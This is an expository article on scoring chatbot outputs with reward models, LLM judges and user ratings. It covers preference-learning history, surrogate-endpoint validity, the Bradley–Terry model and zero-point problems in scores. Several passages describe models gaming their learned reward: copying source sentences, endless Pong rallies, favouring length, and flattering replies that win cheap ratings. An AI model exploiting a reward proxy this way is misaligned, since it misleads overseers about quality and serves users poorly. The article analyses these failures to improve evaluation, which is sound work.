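# Using human preference comparisons and user ratings to score the outputs of generative models

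## What a preference score is and where it came from

A preference score is a number that estimates how much people would like something a generative model has produced, such as a chatbot's reply or an image. A second model learns from examples of what people preferred and can then score material that no person has looked at. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, pick among candidate replies and compare successive releases of a product.

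Suppose a team has two versions of a chatbot and a million logged replies that nobody has judged, but can afford only 400 side-by-side human comparisons. The judges prefer the new version's reply in 53% of them. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus five points, so the team still can't tell which version is better. A preference score lets it use the rest of the log. The team trains or borrows a scoring model, runs it on all million replies, and compares the two versions' average scores. With so many replies, sampling error is negligible. But the team still has to find out whether the score tracks anything it cares about, and scoring another million replies wouldn't help with that.

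A *prompt* is what a person types into the chatbot, and an *output* is what the model returns. A *system version* is one configuration of the product, including the model, its standing instructions and its settings. *Raters* are people the team hires to judge outputs, and *users* are the people who use the product. Raters follow written guidelines and mostly judge answers to questions that somebody else asked, while users judge outputs when they choose to. A rater typically makes a *pairwise comparison*, choosing the better of two outputs to the same prompt. A *user rating* (a thumb, a star count, an emoji) applies to a single output.

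A *reward model* is trained on human preference comparisons or ratings to assign a number, called a *preference score*, to a prompt and output. An *LLM judge* does a similar job, but it is a general language model prompted to grade the output, with or without first being trained on human preferences.

The team can measure each version of the chatbot by averaging the score over its outputs, as above. It can also use the score to select outputs, for instance by generating eight replies and showing the user the top-scoring one. Or it can train the chatbot to produce outputs that score higher. Teams often use one score for several of these purposes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a single model of heart-emoji reactions at Meta both to vet new chatbot versions and to train them.

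To select the best of eight replies, a score only has to rank them correctly, and Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs to do nothing more. Correct ranking isn't enough for comparing averages, though. Suppose version A gives two replies worth 0 and 10, and version B gives two replies worth 4 each. A score that assigns them 0, 5, 4 and 4 ranks every reply correctly, but it gives B the higher average, 4 to 2.5, when A's true average is higher, 5 to 4.

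### Auxiliary supervision

A team collects contractors' choices between pairs of replies to learn about something else, such as whether the replies are correct or whether users are still around next month. That quantity is the *outcome*, which the team cares about but can measure only on a few cases or after a delay. The comparisons are auxiliary supervision, meaning human data that helps estimate another quantity. The score built from them is a *proxy* for the outcome, and the few outputs for which the team has measured the outcome make up its *outcome sample*.

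Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out what auxiliary data of this sort is worth. One of their examples is content moderation. Two AI models each guess how risky a post is, at no cost. A moderator can take a quick look and say which guess is closer, at a cost of 1, or can investigate properly and establish the true risk, at some higher cost ρ. With a budget of B, the moderator has to satisfy

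ρ × (investigations) + (quick looks) ≤ B

If a quick look costs 1 and an investigation costs 10, a budget of 400 covers 20 investigations and 200 quick looks. The quick looks are worth buying only if each one reveals enough for its price. The investigations are necessary because, if their share is zero or negligible, the estimate is inconsistent, meaning it may not approach the true value however many preferences the moderator collects.

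Dong and colleagues reach this result in a model that favors preferences, because it assumes the person always picks the guess closer to the truth. In their test on real data about the politeness of online requests, they computed the preferences from existing human politeness scores instead of asking anyone to choose. A rater comparing two chatbot replies may prefer the longer or friendlier one for reasons that have little to do with whether users stay. If true outcomes are necessary even when every preference is correct, the team almost certainly needs them too.

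### From video clips to summaries

The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the game score, but it's unclear how to write a formula for how well a robot scrambles an egg. Researchers had been experimenting with human rankings in place of such formulas since at least 2011, mostly on small problems.

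In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work with deep neural networks. While the agent practised, their software cut its behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and showed them to a person in pairs. The person picked the clip in which better things happened, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The researchers trained a neural network on these choices to assign rewards, so that a larger gap in total reward between two clips meant a higher probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring one. This relationship follows the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is related to the Elo ratings in chess. The agent trained on the learned reward while the researchers kept correcting it with new comparisons.

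The training required little human work. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each, and the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

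All of these tasks already had a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used afterwards to check the result. In the terms above, they could measure the outcome and see how good the proxy was. They then tried behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the experimenters supplied themselves in under an hour. The learned reward replaced one that nobody could write down, so the experimenters could check the result only by watching the video.

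Two smaller findings matter to anyone who builds a score today. On a task with a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than simulated choices derived from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to favour the robot that stood upright. The instructions therefore shaped what the score measured. In a Pong run that used simulated choices, all the comparisons came from the start of training, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The learned reward fitted the early clips but was wrong about later play.

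The next application was language, where researchers had already tried reinforcement learning with automatic metrics as the reward. The usual metric for summaries, ROUGE, measures the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that models trained on word-overlap metrics tended to drift into text that scored well but was not fluent.

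Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the metric with human choices. Raters saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. For simple matters of style, such as making a story more cheerful, 5,000 choices were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 choices and went wrong because the model learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of its sentences came straight from the source. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written references 84% of the time, and they preferred the article's first three sentences to those references 89% of the time. Raters had been told to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not cover copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. The reward model had learned to match the raters' judgments,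 but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put most of their effort into addressing that weakness. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

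Stiennon and colleagues used the resulting score to evaluate summaries, select among them and train models. It predicted raters' choices better than ROUGE did. ROUGE matched those choices in about 57% of pairs from conventionally trained models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the better models trained on human feedback. The reward model matched 62% of these harder pairs. Generating several summaries and keeping the one with the highest reward score also gave better results than keeping the one with the best ROUGE. When they trained on the score, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) produced summaries that raters preferred to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. However, the score tended to favour longer summaries. When someone had improved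 a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

### InstructGPT

Summarization is a single task with a fairly clear standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to almost anything people typed into a language model. The resulting system, InstructGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many later reward models follow its training procedure.

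OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to judge outputs. The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts. Four fifths came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs before ties were removed.

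Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs because the rater reads the prompt only once, but the pairs are not independent evidence, since each output in a ranking of K outputs appears in K−1 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples and did worse on new ones. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item. The advertised size of a preference dataset can be misleading for the same reason, since 360 pairs may come from only ten prompts with nine ranked outputs each.

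The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A 175-billion-parameter version might have predicted choices a little better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more computation to run. Training uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 1.3 on its own doesn't show whether a reply is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

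They then trained InstructGPT to raise this score. They also used it to choose among saved copies of their models and to decide a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts. For the main results they relied on human judges, who preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The instructions for this final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas the contractors' instructions for producing the training data behind the score had put helpfulness first.

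Two contractors from the training group agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. If raters are interchangeable and judge independently, the best possible predictor would match a rater's choice between 73% and 84% of the time, so the agreement rate isn't necessarily a ceiling on a model's accuracy. The figure would be 73% if all the disagreement came from pairs on which raters split evenly, and 84% if every pair were equally contentious.

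A score fitted to 40 people might only describe those 40 people. To find out, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgments of four groups and had it predict the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the left-out group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time (± 0.9), compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for people whose judgments they had been trained on. Guessing would give 50%. So most of what the models learned from some contractors also applied to the others.

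The test provides much less evidence about people unlike the contractors. All five groups passed the same screening, which favoured candidates who agreed with OpenAI's researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They had the same instructions and could ask the same researchers about hard cases. This shared selection and training should make one group easier to predict from the other four. In a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Over 96% of the data was in English. The drop of 2.8 points measures the effect of changing the individuals while everything else about the pool stayed the same. A team whose users are, for instance, pensioners in Poland can't use it to predict its own drop, or even as a rough bound.

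Ouyang and colleagues loosened one of these conditions by hiring a second set of raters from the same vendors without the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened ones did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is some reassurance about the screening. But GPT-3 was so much weaker that most people would see the difference, so the result doesn't show how well the score predicts unscreened raters' choices between two good replies. Ouyang and colleagues describe the contractors as clearly unrepresentative of the people who would use the models, and add that the researchers' instructions and the customers' choice of prompts also shaped the data. To save money, they had only one rater judge most comparisons, which makes it hard to see where the contractors disagreed.

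### After InstructGPT

Training on human preferences has since become one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which was still being revised in November 2026, places it after instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers have less need for a preference score when a program can verify the result. They still rely mainly on preferences to train style and the many qualities that people can recognise more easily than define.

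Scorers have also become more varied. *Poolwise* (2026) includes experiments with reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, others trained on ratings of single outputs, and one trained on signs of satisfaction in users' conversations. It also includes LLM judges such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose score is the average of ten sampled ratings. All of these scorers return a number, but their scales differ, and a high score reflects a different kind of human judgment in each case.

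Older tools also belong on the list. Gehrmann argues that reward models and the metrics used in translation and summarisation research serve the same purpose under different names, and found that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the fields. In one experiment, he tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark for translation. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, it picked the output that people had rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

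## Choosing the outcome the score is meant to stand in for

Before a team picks a scorer, it should write down the outcome it cares about, the people and content involved, and the decision it has to make. "Is the new chatbot better?" specifies none of these, and a version can be better at billing questions but worse at refunds, or better in English but worse in Polish. The decision determines what the score has to get right. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) separates claims about ranking (version A beats version B) from claims about level (version A resolves 72% of requests). An error that inflates both versions' scores equally doesn't change the ranking, but a team that will only release a version above 70% also needs the level to be right.

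### From a rater's choice to a user who stays

The score can stand in for a rater's choice between two replies, a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the user's task got solved, or whether the user is still using the product or better off six months later. Outcomes later in this list are closer to what most teams care about, but they take longer to measure and are harder to trace to any single reply.

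A rater can judge any reply within minutes, even one that no user has received. But the rater doesn't have the user's problem and won't act on the advice. The rater may also reward whatever is quick to check, as happened in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with summaries copied from the source text.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating comes from the person who had the problem, but often before they have tried the advice. A customer may thank the chatbot for a confident wrong answer and give a low rating to a correct one that refuses a refund. Landesberg and Narayan warn that flattering replies such as "You're absolutely right!" do well on cheap measures but give users little value. They use this as a motivating example and did not measure the effect.

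When the outcome is whether a task was solved, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a support agent judged on true resolution, with no hand-off to a human and no repeat contact within seven days. This is much stricter than a thumbs-up rating, but it still needs some check that the problem is gone, because a customer who gives up doesn't make contact again either.

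Retention takes months to observe, while most online experiments last days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this mismatch. They largely agreed that a change's short-run effect usually has the same sign as its long-run effect. Microsoft, for instance, couldn't find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

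The exceptions fall into a few groups, one of which is changes to content quality, and a new chatbot version is often such a change. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. Bing deliberately made its search results worse, and users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often. All three cases are evidence against using clicks and minutes as proxies, but not necessarily against using a preference score, which might have reflected the difference in quality straight away.

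The workshop participants also found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as the share of users who return within two weeks. So a team that cares about retention should check whether a preference score and two-week retention together predict long-term retention better than two-week retention alone. The score is more likely to help where early measurements are poor, as with rare purchases like travel bookings or after a radical change to the product.

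Retention is still a business outcome. A team can't tell from usage logs whether the chatbot is helping a user or the user has merely formed a habit, so a team that cares about wellbeing will have to ask users about it, probably more than once.

A sensible choice is the outcome closest to the team's ultimate goal that it can measure on at least a few hundred cases before it has to decide. If the team chooses an outcome it can't measure in time, it will have no outcome sample to check the score against.

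### What makes a proxy valid

Medical researchers met this problem early, because a trial that waits for deaths can take a decade. They used substitutes such as tumour size or blood pressure, and often justified them by their correlation with survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. By his definition, a test of whether the treatments differ on the proxy must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he required that the proxy predict the outcome and that, once the proxy is known, the treatment carry no further information about the outcome. For a chatbot, that is

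P(solved | score, version) = P(solved | score)

The criterion requires that, among replies with the same score, the same share solve the user's problem whichever version wrote them. Suppose the new version takes twenty seconds longer to answer, and some users leave before the reply appears. The reward model receives only the text, so the score stays the same while fewer problems get solved, and the criterion fails. Prentice gives the equivalent example of a cancer drug with life-threatening side effects, which can change survival independently of the drug's effect on the tumour.

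In his discussion of breast cancer screening, the proxy was a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer. The category had to be broad enough that cancers outside it carried almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women within it ran the same risk. Broadening the category helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. A chatbot team that turns scores into pass or fail grades has the same difficulty, because a low pass mark groups mediocre replies with excellent ones, and a high one groups near misses with terrible replies. If the mix of replies within a grade differs between the two versions, the grade isn't a valid proxy.

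Prentice also stressed that a proxy is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a valid proxy for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a score that works for comparing two wordings of a chatbot's instructions may not work for comparing two underlying models, so calling a score "validated" means little without naming the kind of change it was validated for.

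Prentice's criterion concerns whether there is an effect at all. For the size of the effect, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, first circulated in 2019, combine two datasets. One comes from an experiment and contains the treatment and several proxies, but not the outcome. The other contains the proxies and the outcome, but not the treatment. From the second dataset, the researcher estimates the *surrogate index*, which is the expected outcome given the proxies and any background traits:

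index(s, x) = E[outcome | proxies = s, traits = x]

The researcher then computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups' averages. Suppose that, in a chatbot's old logs, the share of problems solved is 4 percentage points higher for each extra point of preference score and 3 percentage points lower for each extra follow-up question. If a new version raises the average score by 0.5 and the average number of follow-up questions by 0.2, the predicted increase in the share of problems solved is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 percentage points.

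Provided the experiment itself is sound (random assignment takes care of that), the method rests on two conditions:

- *Surrogacy* is Prentice's requirement that the proxies carry all of the change's effect on the outcome.
- *Comparability* means that people with the same proxies and traits have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets, and that the older data cover the range of proxies and traits found in the experiment.

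Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone can never show that these conditions are false, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. To test the conditions, a team has to measure some true outcomes under the new version. Landesberg and Narayan's test checks whether the new version's average residual is zero.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme whose long-term results were already known. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside and learned the index from three other sites. Using the first six quarters of data, they estimated an effect on employment over nine years that was close to the measured effect, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but the proxies included early employment itself and the other sites ran the same programme, while a preference score is much further removed from retention.

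Using several proxies can be safer than using one. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second proxy should remove some of the bias. A chatbot team could likewise combine the preference score with a record of whether users rephrased their question.

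A proxy that transmits the whole effect can still mislead if something else drives both the proxy and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. For example, easy questions tend to get high-scoring replies and also tend to get solved, so the logs exaggerate the effect of a higher score. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe expected this bias on their platforms, though two companies reported that surrogate indices still led to mostly the same launch decisions.

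Agreement between decisions is less reassuring when few tests show a significant effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with two-month results in Netflix A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random. The two gave the same statistical verdict about 95% of the time, but about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a rule that declared every test inconclusive would have agreed with them 79% of the time. For the decision to release a change, the index had 79% precision, meaning that about a fifth of the releases based on it would have lacked support from the two-month result. Its recall was 65%, so about a third of the changes supported by the two-month result would not have been released.

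LLM judges add their own randomness. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, apply the same two conditions to language models that stand in for human participants. They show that a single sampled answer can be too noisy to satisfy surrogacy even when the average of many answers would come close, which is a reason to average several ratings from a judge. They also conclude that researchers cannot, in general, verify the conditions for a new change without human outcomes.

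### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name *surrogate paradox* to a case in which a treatment improves the proxy, a better proxy improves the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In practice a team usually sees only that the proxy and the outcome are correlated, which is weaker evidence still. Suppose it tests two versions of a support chatbot on 1,000 conversations each:

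| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring replies | 350 of 500 solved (70%) | 385 of 700 solved (55%) |
| Low-scoring replies | 200 of 500 solved (40%) | 90 of 300 solved (30%) |
| All replies | 550 of 1,000 solved (55%) | 475 of 1,000 solved (47.5%) |

The new version gets more high scores, and within each version high-scoring replies solve more problems. But the overall share of solved problems falls by 7.5 points. This could happen if the new version writes friendlier replies and leaves out steps. A team that had outcomes only from the old version would have predicted 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%, a gain of 6 points. The prediction fails because a high-scoring reply from the new version solves the problem less often than one from the old version, which violates surrogacy.

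Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur even with proxies that meet formal criteria of validity. Averaging the scores can cause it. For example, replies scoring 0, 5 and 10 might solve the problem 10%, 70% and 80% of the time, whichever version produced them, so that Prentice's criterion holds. The old version always scores 5, while the new one scores 10 on 60% of questions and 0 on the rest. The new version has a higher average score, at 6, but solves only 52% of problems, compared with 70% for the old one. The surrogate index gives the right answer here because it converts each score into an expected outcome before averaging. In the first example, no conversion learned from the old version's replies could have helped.

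### Four claims about a score

People who call a score valid may mean any of four things. Schultzberg distinguishes them by what the evidence compares:

| Claim | Unit of comparison | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score agrees with people on single outputs | Outputs | Human judgments of the same outputs |
| The score ranks different models as people do | Models | Scores and human preferences for a range of models |
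| The score carries a change's effect within one experiment | Users or conversations | Version, score and outcome for each one |
| Changes in the score predict changes in the outcome | Experiments | Many past experiments, with both changes measured in each |

Most published figures are evidence that people agree in their judgments of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues' test on held-out contractors, for example, did not measure whether users' problems were solved.

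A score and an outcome can agree on the ranking of models entirely because of large gaps in ability, even though this agreement seems more relevant to a release decision. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score has no relationship to the outcome within either group. One group has higher averages on both measures, so pooling them produces an R² of 0.81, and the score appears to explain 81% of the variation in outcomes. The same problem arises when a team uses a leaderboard of weak and strong models to justify a score for small changes to one product.

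To test whether the score accounts for a new version's effect on the outcome in an experiment, a team needs the score and the outcome for the same conversation. Tests on stored prompts provide only the score, because no user acts on the replies. The team could instead score live replies during an A/B test, record which conversations ended in a solution, and compare the versions' solution rates at equal scores, as in the first example above.

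Releasing a change based on the score alone requires evidence that, across experiments, a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome. Cancer research shows that a proxy can predict outcomes for individuals without meeting this requirement. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no detectable tumour after the initial drug treatment had relapses and other events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. Twelve trials of very different treatments are thin evidence, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval was 25%. For a different proxy, survival without recurrence after one type of breast cancer treatment, the corresponding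 figure across eight trials was 85%.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a proxy that predicts how individual patients will do can fail to predict how well a treatment works. Treatments affect the outcome in ways the proxy doesn't capture, some patients are healthier to begin with and do well on both the proxy and the outcome, and doctors respond to the proxy. If doctors treat patients with remaining tumour more aggressively, for example, those patients may catch up with the others. The same thing can happen when a company passes low-scoring chatbot conversations to human agents, since a worse chatbot may then end up with the same share of solved problems as a better one.

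The relationship can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed once predicted treatments' effects on survival very well, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. The R² was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials, by which time doctors had more treatments to use after progression.

Schultzberg proves that neither of the last two claims in the table implies the other. Suppose a higher score leads to more solved problems in half of a team's experiments and to fewer in the other half. The whole effect on solved problems can pass through the score in every experiment, yet the score would be useless for predicting whether the next change will increase or decrease the number of solved problems. Conversely, a series of changes might raise the average score and the share of solved problems by equal amounts, but in different conversations. The score would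 then predict each change's effect on solved problems even though that effect doesn't pass through the score.

A record of comparable experiments is the hardest of these kinds of evidence to get. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have a large, representative set of long-run experiments. A company that has one can use it to decide which changes to release without an A/B test, as Schultzberg proposes. Companies without one can build a record faster by choosing an outcome that takes days to measure instead of months.

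### A template for stating the outcome

A team can adapt this statement for a support chatbot by replacing the words in italics:

> The team is deciding whether to *replace version 12 of the support chatbot with version 13, which has new instructions, for every customer*. The outcome is *the share of conversations that solve the customer's problem*. A conversation counts if *a reviewer confirms that the answer was correct, no human agent had to take over, and the customer did not contact support again about the same problem within seven days*. The people are *all customers in Poland who open a support chat, whether or not they leave a rating*, and the content is *their questions in Polish about billing, delivery and returns over the next three months*. The proxy is *the average preference score on 20,000 recent questions*. The team will check it against *500 randomly chosen conversations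 from each version in a small live trial*. In the past, the score predicted the direction of the effect in *34 of 40 experiments that changed the chatbot's instructions*, but this evidence does not cover *a switch to a different underlying model*.

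## Turning pairwise comparisons into a score

Most reward models get from comparisons to scores through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every output a number, r, and relates the gap between two numbers to how often people choose one output over the other:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between two outputs' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so outputs with equal scores should each win half the time. If raters prefer A to B 75 times in 100, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's score is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. If they prefer B to C 60 times in 100, B's score is ln 1.5, or 0.41, above C's. Adding these differences, A should score about 1.5 above C. We can therefore predict that A will beat C 82 times in 100 before anyone has compared the two.

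According to Sun and Shen, a team that applies this formula to raters assumes that each output has a fixed value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between these biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. (With a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model.) The same formula follows if all raters have the same taste but choose erratically. So a team can't tell from a 75% win rate whether a quarter of its raters firmly prefer B or all of them are a little unsure.

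To train a reward model, developers usually give a language model a new last layer that outputs one number, as Lambert describes and as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The network scores the preferred output and the rejected output separately, and the training loss depends on the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(prompt, preferred) − r(prompt, rejected))

When two outputs have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. When their scores differ by 1.10, the loss is 0.29 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 1.39 if not. If raters prefer one output 75 to 25, the average loss is lowest when that output scores 1.10 higher, so the network learns the size of a preference as well as its direction.

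A wrong click on an obvious pair can do a lot of damage, because a score gap of 5 in the wrong direction produces a loss of 5. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that the lower-scored output wins then never falls below 5%, so no single mistake can produce a loss above 3. The new layer's random starting values also matter, so Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model from between 3 and 10 random starts and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

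Bradley and Terry's method suits tournaments, in which each player plays many games. Sun and Shen cite a public chatbot arena that had collected 1.7 million comparisons between 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, a given output usually appears in only one comparison, so its score depends almost entirely on what the network has learned from similar outputs. Sun and Shen prove that the estimated gaps still approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward changes smoothly between similar outputs.

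### When no single score fits

Suppose the team compares A with C, and A wins only 60 times in 100 instead of the predicted 82. If the model were right, a discrepancy this large would occur about three times in a thousand. More likely, no single set of scores describes these raters' preferences.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether one set of scores can reproduce all the win rates. The log odds around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A, must sum to zero. Here the sum is 1.10 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.10, so no single set of scores fits. Perhaps B contains an obvious mistake, so raters compare A with B on accuracy but A with C on tone. Pooling groups of raters with opposed preferences can also produce a nonzero sum.

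The training software will produce scores anyway. The best fit to these votes predicts that A beats B 67 times in 100, B beats C 52 times and A beats C 68 times, so it misses every observed result by about eight points. If the team had collected 1,000 comparisons of A with C instead of 100, and A had again won 60%, the best fit would put C slightly above B, even though raters chose B over C 60 times in 100. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that, when Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the team chose to compare.

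Passing the loop test doesn't prove that a score is good. Inattentive raters may fall back on a habit, such as picking the more concise answer or the more familiar format. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, even though it isn't what the raters would prefer on reflection.

Ordinary preference datasets provide little evidence about this, because most outputs appear in only one pair, and when one rater ranks several outputs, the ranking is consistent by construction. To run the test, a team has to buy comparisons for it. For example, it could take ten prompts with three outputs each and have a few dozen raters compare all three pairs for each prompt.

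### A free constant for every prompt

Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. This is easy in a tournament. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, which minimises the total variance of the estimates.

Reward models have a worse version of this problem, because raters nearly always compare outputs to the same prompt. Take any reward model r and add a number c that depends only on the prompt x:

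r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two outputs A and B to that prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The constant cancels, so both models assign the same probability to every choice and have the same loss. No number of same-prompt comparisons can therefore favour one over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt". The zero point that Ouyang and colleagues chose for InstructGPT doesn't remove this arbitrariness, because it shifted every prompt's scores by the same amount.

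This matters a lot for a proxy. Suppose equally good replies happen to score 1 on delivery questions and 4 on refund questions. Last month, half of the questions to version 12 of a chatbot were about refunds, and its average score was 2.5. This month, 70% of the questions to version 13 are about refunds, so its average is 3.1, an increase of 0.6 even though the replies are no better.

The prompt-specific constants cancel when both versions answer the same prompts. Assigning users to versions at random makes the constants cancel on average, though they still add noise. Nothing makes them cancel when the team compares one month's log with the next or applies a rule such as "block any reply that scores below 2".

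Because a network computes every score with one function, it can't set each prompt's constant independently. But the comparisons don't correct the constants it ends up with. *Poolwise* measured the effect on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public sets of chatbot replies that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. In HelpSteer2, almost none of the variation in human ratings was between prompts. When six reward models scored the same replies, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in their scores. In the original HelpSteer, where some prompts did get better replies than others, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. The constants therefore carry some information about the quality of a prompt's replies, but a team can't assume they are accurate.

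Fixed cut-offs also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept the top 30% of replies in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better replies in HelpSteer2, since the replies in the two sets came from different sources.

### Fixing the zero point

The simplest remedy is to report a *win rate* against a reference output for the same prompt, averaging sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)) over prompts. Subtracting the reference's reward cancels the constant. The reference should be of middling quality, because differences between versions are hard to see if every version beats it 97% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose the baseline for their human comparisons for this reason.

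But a win rate is meaningful only relative to its reference. In the example above, C's win rate against A is 40% and B's is 25%, yet raters prefer B to C when they see the two together. A team deciding whether to replace version 12 with version 13 should therefore use version 12's replies as the reference.

The average score gap is also worth checking, because it can disagree with the win rate. If version 13 scores 0.3 higher on nine prompts and 4 lower on the tenth, its expected win rate is 52%, but its average score is 0.13 lower. Which measure matters depends on how bad the tenth reply is for the person who gets it.

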